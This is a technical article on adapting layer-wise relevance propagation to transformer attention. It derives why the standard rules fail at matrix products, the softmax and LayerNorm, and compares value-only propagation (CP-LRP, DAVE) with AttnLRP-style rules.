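# Relevance propagation through transformer attention: values only, or queries and keys as well

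## Relevance propagation and the vision transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It divides the network's score for a class, such as "cat", among the neurons of the layer below, and continues layer by layer until every pixel of the image has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for the image classifiers of the time in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, whose central operation is attention, and LRP's original rules do not fit attention. Researchers have adapted the rules in two ways, one sending relevance through only part of the attention operation and the other through all of it, so the two can explain the same prediction differently.

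LRP is one of many attribution methods, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to a chosen output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls these numbers an attribution map when they have the same layout as the input, one for each pixel. The map is usually shown as a heatmap, with red for pixels that raised the output and blue for pixels that lowered it. In LRP, a pixel's number is its relevance, the share of the model's output score that the method assigns to it. Neurons and tokens have relevance in the same sense. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

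Such maps can reveal behaviour that an accuracy figure does not show. When Bach and colleagues explained a classifier's decisions on photographs of aeroplanes, blue sky seemed to count in favour of "aeroplane", while the tails of the aircraft consistently received negative relevance.

### From the output score to the pixels

LRP needs one ordinary forward pass, which fixes the activation of every neuron. The relevance of the chosen output neuron is then its own score, usually the raw score before any conversion to a probability, and all other output neurons start at zero. From there the method works downward. It splits the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron $j$ into messages $R_{i \leftarrow j}$, one for each neuron $i$ that feeds into $j$. The relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the messages that reach it:

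$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The main constraint on the messages is conservation: the total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer. If the messages from each neuron add up to that neuron's relevance, the pixel relevances add up to the output score $f(x)$:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

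The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares the conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, since whatever flows into a neuron also flows out of it. Conservation gives the relevance values a scale. If the score is 10 and an image patch has relevance 2, the patch accounts for a fifth of the score.

Conservation does not determine how relevance should be divided among the inputs, however. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad rule for a linear classifier. The rule conserves the total exactly but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel of a photograph classified as "cat" could count against "cat". They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. Choosing among those algorithms requires further argument, for attention as well as for simpler layers.

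### Three rules for a linear layer

In a linear layer, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, and the neuron's value is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is a learned constant, the bias. The obvious way to divide $R_j$ is in proportion to the contributions, $R_{i \leftarrow j} = (z_{ij}/z_j)\,R_j$. But when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the messages become enormous. The three common rules differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

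The **epsilon rule** adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign of $z_j$, to keep it away from zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ absorbs a little relevance, so conservation is only approximate. The bias absorbs some too, a fraction $b_j/z_j$ when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, regard the bias's share as preserved because the bias can be treated as an extra neuron whose activation is always one. They use "bias term" more broadly, for any part of a linearised function that belongs to no input. Much of the later disagreement about attention concerns how much relevance such a term may absorb.

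The **gamma rule** gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output, which reduces noise in the map. For a positive $z_j$, with $z^+ = \max(z, 0)$, it enlarges the positive contributions and then divides the relevance in proportion to the enlarged values $\tilde z_{ij}$:

$$\tilde z_{ij} = z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+, \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{\tilde z_{ij}}{b_j + \sum_k \tilde z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

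For a negative $z_j$, the negative parts $z^- = \min(z, 0)$ replace the positive ones. The original version covered only the positive case because it was meant for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose outputs are never negative. Transformers also have negative activations, so Achtibat and colleagues use the signed version. With $\gamma = 0$ the formula reduces to the proportional rule, and as $\gamma$ grows the opposing contributions fade out. The noise reduction matters a good deal in vision transformers.

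The **alpha-beta rule** handles positive and negative contributions separately, so that they cannot cancel in a shared denominator, and lets the user decide how strongly counter-evidence shows:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0$$

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses this form. The 2015 paper adds the negative term instead of subtracting it, so its condition is $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Setting $\beta$ to zero discards negative contributions.

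The rules can assign very different relevance to the same inputs. Suppose, for example, that a neuron has relevance 1, no bias, and two inputs that contribute 3 and −2.9, so that $z_j = 0.1$.

| Rule | Relevance of the input contributing 3 | Relevance of the input contributing −2.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 30 | −29 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 15 | −14.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.94 | −0.94 | 1 |
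| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The example uses an epsilon of 0.1, which is much too large for real use, only to make the loss visible. With a realistic value, the epsilon rule would give numbers close to 30 and −29. Such large values of opposite sign are tolerable in one neuron, but over many layers they add up to a speckled heatmap.

Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, such mixtures produce maps that match the model's behaviour better than any single rule does. The taxonomy places the gamma rule in the upper layers of a classifier, while *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* recommends it for the lower convolutional layers. A comparison of two treatments of attention therefore has to use the same linear-layer rules for both. Otherwise, a difference caused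 by the gamma rule could be mistaken for an effect of attention.

### Gradient×Input

A simpler attribution method multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This is Gradient×Input. It looks unrelated to LRP, but in a linear layer the two are the same. Write $g_j$ for the derivative of $f$ with respect to $z_j$. Gradient×Input gives the layer's output neuron the relevance $R_j = z_j g_j$. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to input $i$ is $\sum_j w_{ij} g_j$. Multiplying by $x_i$ gives

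$$R_i = \sum_j x_i w_{ij}\, g_j = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

which is the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out a practical benefit: the gradient version involves no division, so it needs no stabilising constant.

Whether a whole network behaves this way depends on its non-linear functions. A ReLU passes a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its slope is one for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Gradient×Input then passes relevance through it exactly as LRP does. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proved the equivalence for piecewise-linear activations, with biases included, as epsilon goes to zero. Ancona and colleagues explain that the equivalence does not extend to all activations because, at a non-linearity $h$, LRP in effect uses the ratio $h(z)/z$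 where the gradient uses the slope $h'(z)$. The two are equal for a ReLU but can differ for other functions.

Vision transformers instead use the GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. At $z = 1$, the ratio of its output to its input is about 0.84 and its slope is about 1.08, so Gradient×Input would assign 29 per cent more relevance to the GELU's input than to its output. LRP avoids this with the identity rule, which passes relevance unchanged through any function with one input and one output.

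The link between the methods is useful for diagnosis as well. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, rewrite Gradient×Input as a relevance rule for any component with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

One can then check each component of a network to see whether it changes the total relevance. In a transformer, attention is one of the components that does.

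### The parts of a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 patches. A linear layer turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, the patch's token, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also includes a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. The classifier computes the class scores from this token's state after the last layer.

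The tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers. The common ViT-Base model has 12 of them, with tokens of 768 numbers each. If $X$ is the matrix of all tokens, one layer computes

$$X' = X + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)), \qquad X'' = X' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X'))$$

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each token's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is two linear layers with a GELU between them. The additions of $X$ and $X'$ are residual connections, which carry each token's old state past the block, so the block only computes a change to it.

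LRP already has rules for much of the vision transformer. The linear layers use one of the three rules, and the GELU uses the identity rule. A residual connection adds two terms, so relevance is divided between them in proportion to their values. This conserves the total relevance but can be unstable. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) shows this with the summands $e^a$ and $1 - e^a$. When $a$ is large, both summands are very large in magnitude but add up to 1, so they receive very large relevances of opposite sign.

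LayerNorm and the MLP work on each token separately, and only attention moves information between tokens. The class token starts with no information about the image, so everything a patch contributes to the class score must pass through attention in at least one layer. A patch's relevance therefore depends heavily on how the method treats attention.

### Attention

Attention replaces each token with a weighted mixture drawn from all tokens. Three learned linear layers compute three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the operation is

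$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector. For a single token $j$ the same thing reads

$$o_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\, v_i, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{\exp(s_{ji})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{jk})}, \qquad s_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The value $v_i$ is the content that token $i$ contributes to the mixture. The weight on that content increases with the dot product of the receiving token's query and token $i$'s key. The scaled dot products $s_{ji}$ are the attention logits. The softmax turns each row of logits into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights form the attention matrix $A$.

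A ViT does this several times in parallel, which is called multi-head attention. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, and a final linear layer combines the heads' outputs. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a prediction involves 144 attention matrices, each 197 × 197.

In the second equation, $O = AV$, the network computes both the attention weights $A$ and the values $V$ from the same image tokens. The rules above rely on the weights being fixed, as they are in an ordinary linear layer. As Ali and colleagues note, the output of attention depends on a token in two ways, explicitly through the values and again through the weights.

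A patch can affect the prediction through its value, by supplying content that ends up in the class token, or through its query and key, by changing where tokens attend. Its key sets its weight in every other token's mixture and, because the weights in a row sum to one, shifts all the other weights in that row. Its query determines how much content the patch takes from each token. The effect can also be indirect. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a leash, and in an early layer the class token takes up a little content from the leash. This changes the class token's query in the next layer so that it puts more weight on the dog's face. The leash has then raised the score for "dog", although most of the content behind that score came from the face.

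Existing methods differ on whether the leash gets credit for this. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) contrasts two approaches. The conservative propagation of Ali and colleagues holds $A$ fixed and sends relevance through the values only, which explains the prediction given the attention pattern that occurred. The AttnLRP rules of Achtibat and colleagues also send relevance through the softmax and the query-key product, so they explain part of why that pattern occurred. The choice between them depends on whether an explanation should count only the content that a patch supplies or also its influence on where the model attends.

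## Why attention breaks the standard relevance rules

The standard LRP rules require each operation to multiply its inputs by fixed weights. Three operations in a transformer layer do not meet this requirement: matrix products in which both factors depend on the image, the softmax, and the division by the standard deviation in LayerNorm. Under these rules, the products create relevance, the division removes nearly all of it, and the softmax changes the total by an amount that varies from image to image.

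A theorem of Euler's about scaling predicts what happens at the products and at the division. Suppose that multiplying all inputs of a function by $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\, f(x)$$

The left side is the total that Gradient×Input assigns to the inputs. A linear layer without a bias has $k = 1$, so the total stays the same. A product of two inputs has $k = 2$, a number divided by the standard deviation of its group has $k = 0$, and the softmax has no fixed $k$.

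### Products of two inputs

Suppose $y = ab$, with $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, and $y$ has a relevance of 12. To apply the epsilon rule to $a$, one treats $b$ as a fixed weight. Then $a$ is the only input, so it receives all 12. Treating $a$ as the fixed weight likewise gives $b$ a relevance of 12, so the two factors together have a relevance of 24.

The same thing happens in the matrix product $O = AV$. Write $R_{jp}$ for the relevance of $O_{jp}$, the $p$-th number in the output for token $j$. The epsilon rule, applied once to the values and once to the attention weights, gives

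$$R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{O_{jp}+\varepsilon}, \qquad R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{O_{jp}+\varepsilon}$$

(with $\varepsilon$ taking the sign of $O_{jp}$). Adding up all entries of both matrices, and using $\sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip} = O_{jp}$, gives

$$\sum_{i,p} R(V_{ip}) + \sum_{j,i} R(A_{ji}) = 2\sum_{j,p}\frac{O_{jp}}{O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R_{jp} \approx 2\sum_{j,p} R_{jp}$$

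Chefer and colleagues proved that the rule without the epsilon conserves relevance when a layer adds two inputs, but not always when it multiplies two matrices. Achtibat and colleagues extended the proof to small positive values of epsilon. They also showed that a rule that counts only positive contributions has the same defect.

Attention contains a second such product, $QK^\top$, which doubles the relevance that reaches the logits. If the softmax passes relevance through unchanged, a block that receives relevance $R$ passes $R$ to each of the values, queries and keys.

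The standard rules triple the relevance that passes through the attention block but not the relevance that residual connections carry around it, so dividing by three at the end does not correct the result. Suppose a relevance of 10 reaches a residual connection, which sends 5 into the block and 5 around it. The block turns its 5 into 15, so attention appears to account for three quarters of the total instead of half.

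Halving the relevance of each factor restores the total exactly, as does giving all of it to the value and none to the attention weight. Conservation alone therefore does not determine whether queries and keys should receive any relevance.

### The softmax's bias term

Consider one row of attention logits $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and the weights $A_1, \dots, A_N$ that the softmax computes from them. The derivative of $A_i$ with respect to $s_k$ is $A_i(1 - A_i)$ if $k = i$ and $-A_iA_k$ otherwise. Linearising the softmax at the actual logits therefore splits each weight into two parts:

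$$A_i = \underbrace{A_i\,(s_i - \bar s)}_{\text{from the logits}} + \underbrace{A_i\,(1 - s_i + \bar s)}_{\text{bias term}}, \qquad \bar s = \sum_k A_k s_k$$

When all logits are zero, every token gets the weight $1/N$, which is 1/197 in a ViT-Base. The part from the logits is then zero, and the bias term is the whole weight. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that a relevance rule for the softmax should include a bias term, since part of the output exists whatever the inputs are. When one token has nearly all the weight, $\bar s$ is close to that token's logit, so the part from the logits again approaches zero and the bias term makes up almost all of the weight.

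Strict conservation requires the logits to receive the bias term's relevance anyway. Researchers have either divided it equally among the logits or applied the identity rule, which gives each logit the relevance of its own attention weight. Both methods can give substantial relevance to a logit that is zero or close to zero.

The damage appears one step further down, where the epsilon rule passes a logit's relevance on to the query and key components. The logit is a sum of products of these components, so the rule divides by the logit. If two products, 2 and −1.999, add up to a logit of 0.001 with a relevance of 0.1, they receive relevances of 200 and −199.9. These still sum to 0.1, so conservation holds, but the individual values are useless, and the layers below can enlarge them again.

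Under the usual rules, a neuron with a value of zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance from that layer. This works for operations whose output is zero whenever their input is zero. The softmax is different because it turns a zero logit into a positive attention weight, and that weight can have relevance.

One could also leave out the bias term and divide only by the part from the logits. Achtibat and colleagues warn that this can reverse the sign of the relevance. This happens for every token whose logit lies below the weighted average, because $A_i(s_i - \bar s)$ in the formula above is then negative, while an attention weight is always positive. The denominator is again close to zero when a logit is close to the average.

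A test by Achtibat and colleagues on LLaMa 2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter language model, shows how bad this gets in practice. They gave the model a Wikipedia passage about Mount Everest, asked how high the 1922 expedition had climbed, and explained one correctly predicted digit of the answer using four treatments of the softmax. When they stopped relevance at the softmax, or let a bias term absorb part of it, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4. When they divided the bias term's relevance equally, or used the identity rule, the values ranged from $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$ and the heatmaps looked like random noise. Both failed versions used their own rules for every other layer, so the softmax rule was the cause. They tested only one prompt, but an error of that size leaves little doubt that the two rules are unusable in a deep model.

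### The total for one attention head

Plain Gradient×Input avoids the explosion because it involves no division and leaves the bias term its share of the relevance. But it does not conserve relevance. For a single head, we can calculate exactly how far the total is off.

Take one receiving token with query $q$, and let each token $i$ have a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ that is a single number. The output is $O = \sum_i A_i v_i$, with logits $s_i = q \cdot k_i/\sqrt d$. Let the relevance of the output be $O$ itself. The values receive

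$$\sum_i v_i\,\frac{\partial O}{\partial v_i} = \sum_i A_i v_i = O$$

This already accounts for the whole output. For the query and keys, one first needs the derivative with respect to a logit, which follows from the softmax derivatives above:

$$\frac{\partial O}{\partial s_i} = \sum_k v_k \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_i} = A_i\,(v_i - O)$$

Raising a logit therefore raises the output only if that token's value is above the current average. Each logit is linear in the query, so multiplying the query by its derivative gives

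$$q \cdot \frac{\partial O}{\partial q} = \sum_i s_i\,\frac{\partial O}{\partial s_i} = \sum_i A_i s_i v_i - \Big(\sum_i A_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i A_i v_i\Big) = \mathrm{Cov}_A(s, v)$$

This is the covariance of the logits and the values, with the attention weights as probabilities. Each logit is also linear in its key, so the keys together receive the same amount. The total is

$$O + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_A(s, v)$$

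Following the relevance backward one operation at a time shows where the extra term comes from.

| After passing back through | Values | Rest of the attention computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product of weights and values | $O$ | $O$, in the attention weights | $2O$ |
| The softmax | $O$ | $\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v)$, in the logits | $O + \mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v)$ |
| The query-key product | $O$ | $2\,\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v)$, in the query and keys | $O + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v)$ |

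In the backward pass, the product of attention weights and values doubles the relevance. The softmax's bias term then absorbs $O - \mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v)$, and the query-key product doubles the relevance that remains in the logits.

The covariance is zero if all logits are equal, all values are equal, or one token has all the attention. If tokens with higher logits tend to have higher values, the covariance is positive and the total is larger than the output. If they tend to have lower values, the covariance is negative and the total is smaller than the output. When the output is positive and the covariance is below $-O/2$, the total is negative, so the inputs would appear to have reduced an output that they produced.

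Ali and colleagues derived the corresponding equation for whole token vectors. Let the tokens $x_i$ supply the keys and values and the tokens $x'_j$ supply the queries. In a vision transformer these are the same tokens. If $y_j$ is the head's output for token $j$ and $f$ is the class score, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(s_j, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

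where $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ uses row $j$ of the attention matrix as the probabilities. Ali and colleagues state this for logits and tokens whose weighted means are zero. The assumption is unnecessary. The two extra terms in their general formula are weighted means of $s\,(x - \bar x)$ and $(s - \bar s)\,x$, and both equal the covariance whatever the means are. Their equation does leave out the learned biases of the query and key layers, which change the total further before relevance reaches the tokens.

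Ali and colleagues expect the covariance to often be non-zero, because the same tokens determine both the logits and the values. The size of the error differs between heads and depends on how strongly the class score responds to each head's output. Some heads will therefore have too much influence on the explanation and others too little, and rescaling the final heatmap cannot correct this.

### LayerNorm

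LayerNorm is not part of attention, but relevance has to pass through 24 of them in the layers of a ViT-Base. Subtracting the mean is linear and conserves relevance. The problem lies in dividing the centred numbers $\tilde x_i$ by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{\tilde x_i}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \varepsilon}$$

The $\varepsilon$ here belongs to the network, where it prevents division by zero, and has nothing to do with the epsilon rule. Changing one $\tilde x_i$ changes $y_i$ directly, and it also changes $\sigma$, which affects every output. For a token of $D$ numbers the derivatives are

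$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde x_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\delta_{ij} - \frac{y_i y_j}{D}\Big)$$

with $\delta_{ij}$ equal to one if $i = j$ and zero otherwise. Multiplying by $\tilde x_i$ and summing over the inputs gives

$$\sum_i \tilde x_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde x_i} = y_j\Big(1 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_i y_i^2\Big) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \varepsilon}\;y_j$$

With a variance of 1 and the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about one millionth of the total relevance reaches the inputs, and the bias term absorbs the rest. This happens because doubling all of a token's numbers also doubles their standard deviation, so the output stays almost the same. Individual inputs can still have large relevances, but the positive and negative ones almost cancel.

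Ali and colleagues solve this by holding $1/\sigma$ constant at the value from the forward pass. LayerNorm then only subtracts a mean and multiplies by a fixed number. Both steps are linear, so the proportional rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \tfrac1D)}{\sum_k x_k\,(\delta_{kj} - \tfrac1D)}\,R(y_j)$$

The constant cancels. In practice nobody has to program this formula, because ordinary Gradient×Input gives the same result when the standard deviation is excluded from the calculation of derivatives. Deep-learning software has a command for this, usually called "detach".

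Holding LayerNorm's standard deviation constant is the same kind of simplification as holding the attention weights constant, because both ignore how the input determined a multiplier. It loses much less, though, since the standard deviation is one number per token and carries no information from other tokens, whereas the attention weights determine which tokens contribute at all. Achtibat and colleagues reject the fixed attention matrix but derive a rule equivalent to fixing the standard deviation, by linearising the division at zero instead of at the actual input. Both treatments of attention handle LayerNorm in the same way, so LayerNorm cannot explain the differences between their heatmaps.

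Ali and colleagues checked conservation in two trained transformers, one for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and one for recognising handwritten digits from graphs of image regions. For each example, they compared the model's output with the sum of the input relevances. With Gradient×Input, the two often differed widely, and for the digits they were almost anticorrelated. The two nearly agreed when the attention weights and the standard deviations were held constant. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to biases in the linear layers. The MLPs may also have contributed, because this early implementation had no LRP rule for their activation functions, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out.

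That comparison changes attention and LayerNorm together, but another of their experiments separates them. Starting from an empty input, they restored the parts an explanation ranked highest, one by one, and measured how quickly the model's confidence in the correct class rose. On the film reviews, Gradient×Input scored 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, and fixing only LayerNorm raised it to 0.907. The LayerNorm fix alone also beat the attention fix alone on the eight other datasets. None of the models was a vision transformer, but the result suggests that a baseline that leaves LayerNorm uncorrected will look bad in any comparison of attention rules, for reasons unrelated to attention.

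### Early repairs

The first attempts to use LRP with attention came from machine translation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) used it to measure how much each word contributes to a translation model's hidden states. Their rules divide relevance proportionally in matrix products and ignore non-linear activation functions. Achtibat and colleagues assume that the rules also ignore the softmax, which Ding and colleagues did not discuss separately. On that reading, the rules double the relevance at matrix products and apply the unstable identity rule to the softmax.

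*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) applies the same rules to a transformer. It also gives a separate rule for multiplying individual numbers, in which each factor receives relevance in proportion to its size. If an attention weight of 0.1 multiplies a value of 5, the weight gets 2 per cent of the relevance and the value gets 98 per cent. This rule conserves the total relevance, but the split depends on the scale of the values, and the rule fails when the factors add up to zero.

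Voita and colleagues wanted to find out which attention heads matter, so they stopped at the heads and never carried relevance down to the input words. They added up the relevance of each head's neurons, normalised the results within each layer and averaged them over many sentences. A few heads in each layer were far more relevant than the others. A separate experiment with learned on-off switches for the heads supported this ranking. The model could lose 38 of its 48 encoder heads with a drop of only 0.15 points in BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, and the specialised heads that LRP had ranked highly were among the last to be removed. Flawed rules were evidently good enough for this purpose. Normalising within a layer removes any error that multiplies all its heads by the same factor, and averaging over sentences smooths out other errors, but a heatmap for one image benefits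 from neither step.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov published revised rules in 2021. According to Achtibat and colleagues, these rules linearise the softmax and LayerNorm properly but divide the bias term's relevance equally among the inputs, which makes both operations unstable. For the matrix products, the rules use only positive contributions, which still doubles the relevance.

Chefer and colleagues were the first of these groups to work on vision transformers, and they dealt with the doubling directly. Their LRP step sends relevance to both inputs of a product or a residual connection and then rescales it. If the two inputs $u$ and $v$ have provisional totals $S_u$ and $S_v$, and the relevance from above is $R$, the relevance of each element of $u$ becomes

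$$\bar R_j^{u} = R_j^{u}\cdot\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|}\cdot\frac{R}{S_u}$$

and likewise for $v$. The new totals always add up to $R$, and for a positive $R$ neither can be negative or larger than $R$. In a matrix product both provisional totals equal $R$, as the derivation above showed, so the formula simply halves every relevance. AttnLRP later arrived at the same equal split from theory.

The rescaling also keeps relevance stable across the residual connections. In the earlier example, the summands $e^a$ and $1 - e^a$ now each receive about half of the total. However, the summand $1 - e^a$ is negative and had negative relevance, and rescaling makes its relevance positive, so a branch that on balance counted against the class now appears to support it.

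Chefer and colleagues applied the identity rule to the softmax, which did not solve the problem. That rule is one of the two treatments that produced values near $10^{15}$ in the language model. Their final heatmaps combine the LRP relevances with gradients of the attention weights, so they do not depend on LRP alone. The table summarises the early rules, following the comparison by Achtibat and colleagues.

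| Rules | Softmax | Matrix products | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, reused by Voita and colleagues | Identity rule (assumed), unstable | Proportional rule for both factors, doubles relevance | No rule given |
| Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021 | Bias term divided equally, unstable | Positive contributions of both factors, doubles relevance | Bias term divided equally, unstable |
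| Chefer and colleagues | Identity rule, unstable | Proportional rule with rescaling, conserves relevance | Identity rule, conserves relevance |

By 2021, researchers had workable rules for the products and for LayerNorm, but every method that sent relevance through the softmax assigned all of it to the logits. The two later methods do not. CP-LRP sends no relevance into the softmax, and AttnLRP assigns the bias term its share.

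## Value-only propagation

Value-only propagation sends no relevance into the softmax. It keeps the attention matrix $A$ exactly as the forward pass computed it and treats the entries as if they were learned weights. The output $O = AV$ is then a linear function of the values, so the proportional rule for linear layers applies:

$$R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{jp}$$

Here token $i$ supplies the content, token $j$ receives it, and $p$ indexes the components of a value vector. The attention weights receive no relevance, so the logits, queries and keys receive none either.

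To check conservation, add up the relevance of all tokens' values for one component:

$$\sum_i R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{R_{jp}}{O_{jp}}\sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip} = \sum_j R_{jp}$$

The inner sum is $O_{jp}$, which cancels with the denominator. Each component's total relevance stays the same, so attention moves relevance between tokens but never between components. A small epsilon in the denominator removes a little relevance, as in any linear layer.

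One step further down, the value layer $V = XW + b$ can lose some relevance to its learned bias. Each row of $A$ sums to one, so $O_{jp}$ contains the bias $b_p$ exactly once, whatever the attention pattern. The bias therefore absorbs the fraction $b_p/O_{jp}$ of the relevance.

As with LayerNorm, nobody has to program the formula. If $g_{jp}$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to $O_{jp}$, then $R_{jp} = O_{jp}\,g_{jp}$ and the rule becomes

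$$R(V_{ip}) = V_{ip}\sum_j A_{ji}\,g_{jp}$$

which is each value times its own derivative. Ordinary backpropagation already computes that derivative. The only change to the code is to detach $A$, so that the software does not continue from $A$ into the softmax.

Detaching $A$ does not change the relevance of this layer's values, but it changes the relevance of the tokens that produced them. Each token feeds a query layer, a key layer and a value layer, and ordinary backpropagation sums the derivatives from all three. With $A$ detached, only the value layer contributes. For the single head analysed in the previous section, this removes the term $2\,\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v)$ and leaves a total relevance of exactly $O$.

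### CP-LRP

Ali and colleagues applied this treatment to transformers in 2022, in the method now called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. They wanted a rule that conserves relevance by design, and a head with fixed weights is a linear layer. They also had a precedent in LSTMs, an older kind of sequence network that multiplies its signals by gates, which are numbers it computes from the input. Earlier work had treated those gates as constants, and Ali and colleagues describe attention weights as gating terms too.

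CP-LRP, which also holds LayerNorm's standard deviations constant, scored higher than Gradient×Input on all nine datasets in the restoration test described in the previous section. It also beat a method by Chefer and colleagues that combines attention matrices with their gradients.

Most of that improvement, however, came from the LayerNorm fix, which raised the average score by 0.049. Fixing the attention weights as well added only 0.006, though it improved the score on every dataset, both in this test and in a second one that removes the lowest-ranked parts first. Fixing the attention weights alone lowered the score on two datasets. CP-LRP's success is therefore only weak evidence for its treatment of attention.

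### DAVE: the whole network as a linear map

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, arrive at the same treatment from the product rule of calculus. Attention, LayerNorm and the GELU each apply to their input a linear operation that itself depends on the input. Apart from a constant bias, each has the form $F(X) = L(X)\,X$. A small change $dX$ then changes the output in two ways:

$$dF = \underbrace{L(X)\,dX}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{(dL)\,X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

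The effective transformation is what the layer does to its input with $L$ held fixed. The operator variation is the effect of the change in $L$. In an attention layer, $L$ contains the attention matrix, so the operator variation is the input's entire effect through the queries and keys. DAVE drops it in every layer.

For the GELU, this gives the identity rule. The GELU computes $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than $z$. With $\Phi(z)$ held fixed, the input's relevance is $z\,\Phi(z)$ times the derivative passed back to the GELU's output, which equals the output's relevance.

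Once every $L$ is fixed, the network's computation for one image $x$ becomes a single linear map plus a constant:

$$f(x) = \sum_d w_d(x)\,x_d + c(x)$$

The weights $w_d$ combine the attention matrices, the learned layers, the standard deviations and the GELU factors, and differ from image to image. Multiplying each weight by its pixel gives an attribution map. Up to this point, DAVE is CP-LRP with the proportional rule in the linear layers and the identity rule for the GELU.

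Wróbel and colleagues leave out the operator variation because it can make a map unstable. For example, suppose the effective transformation in one dimension is $L(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, which always lies between 0.99 and 1.01. The output $L(x)\,x$ is then always within 1 per cent of $x$, but near $x = 1$ its derivative swings between about −9 and 11 because the sine changes so quickly.

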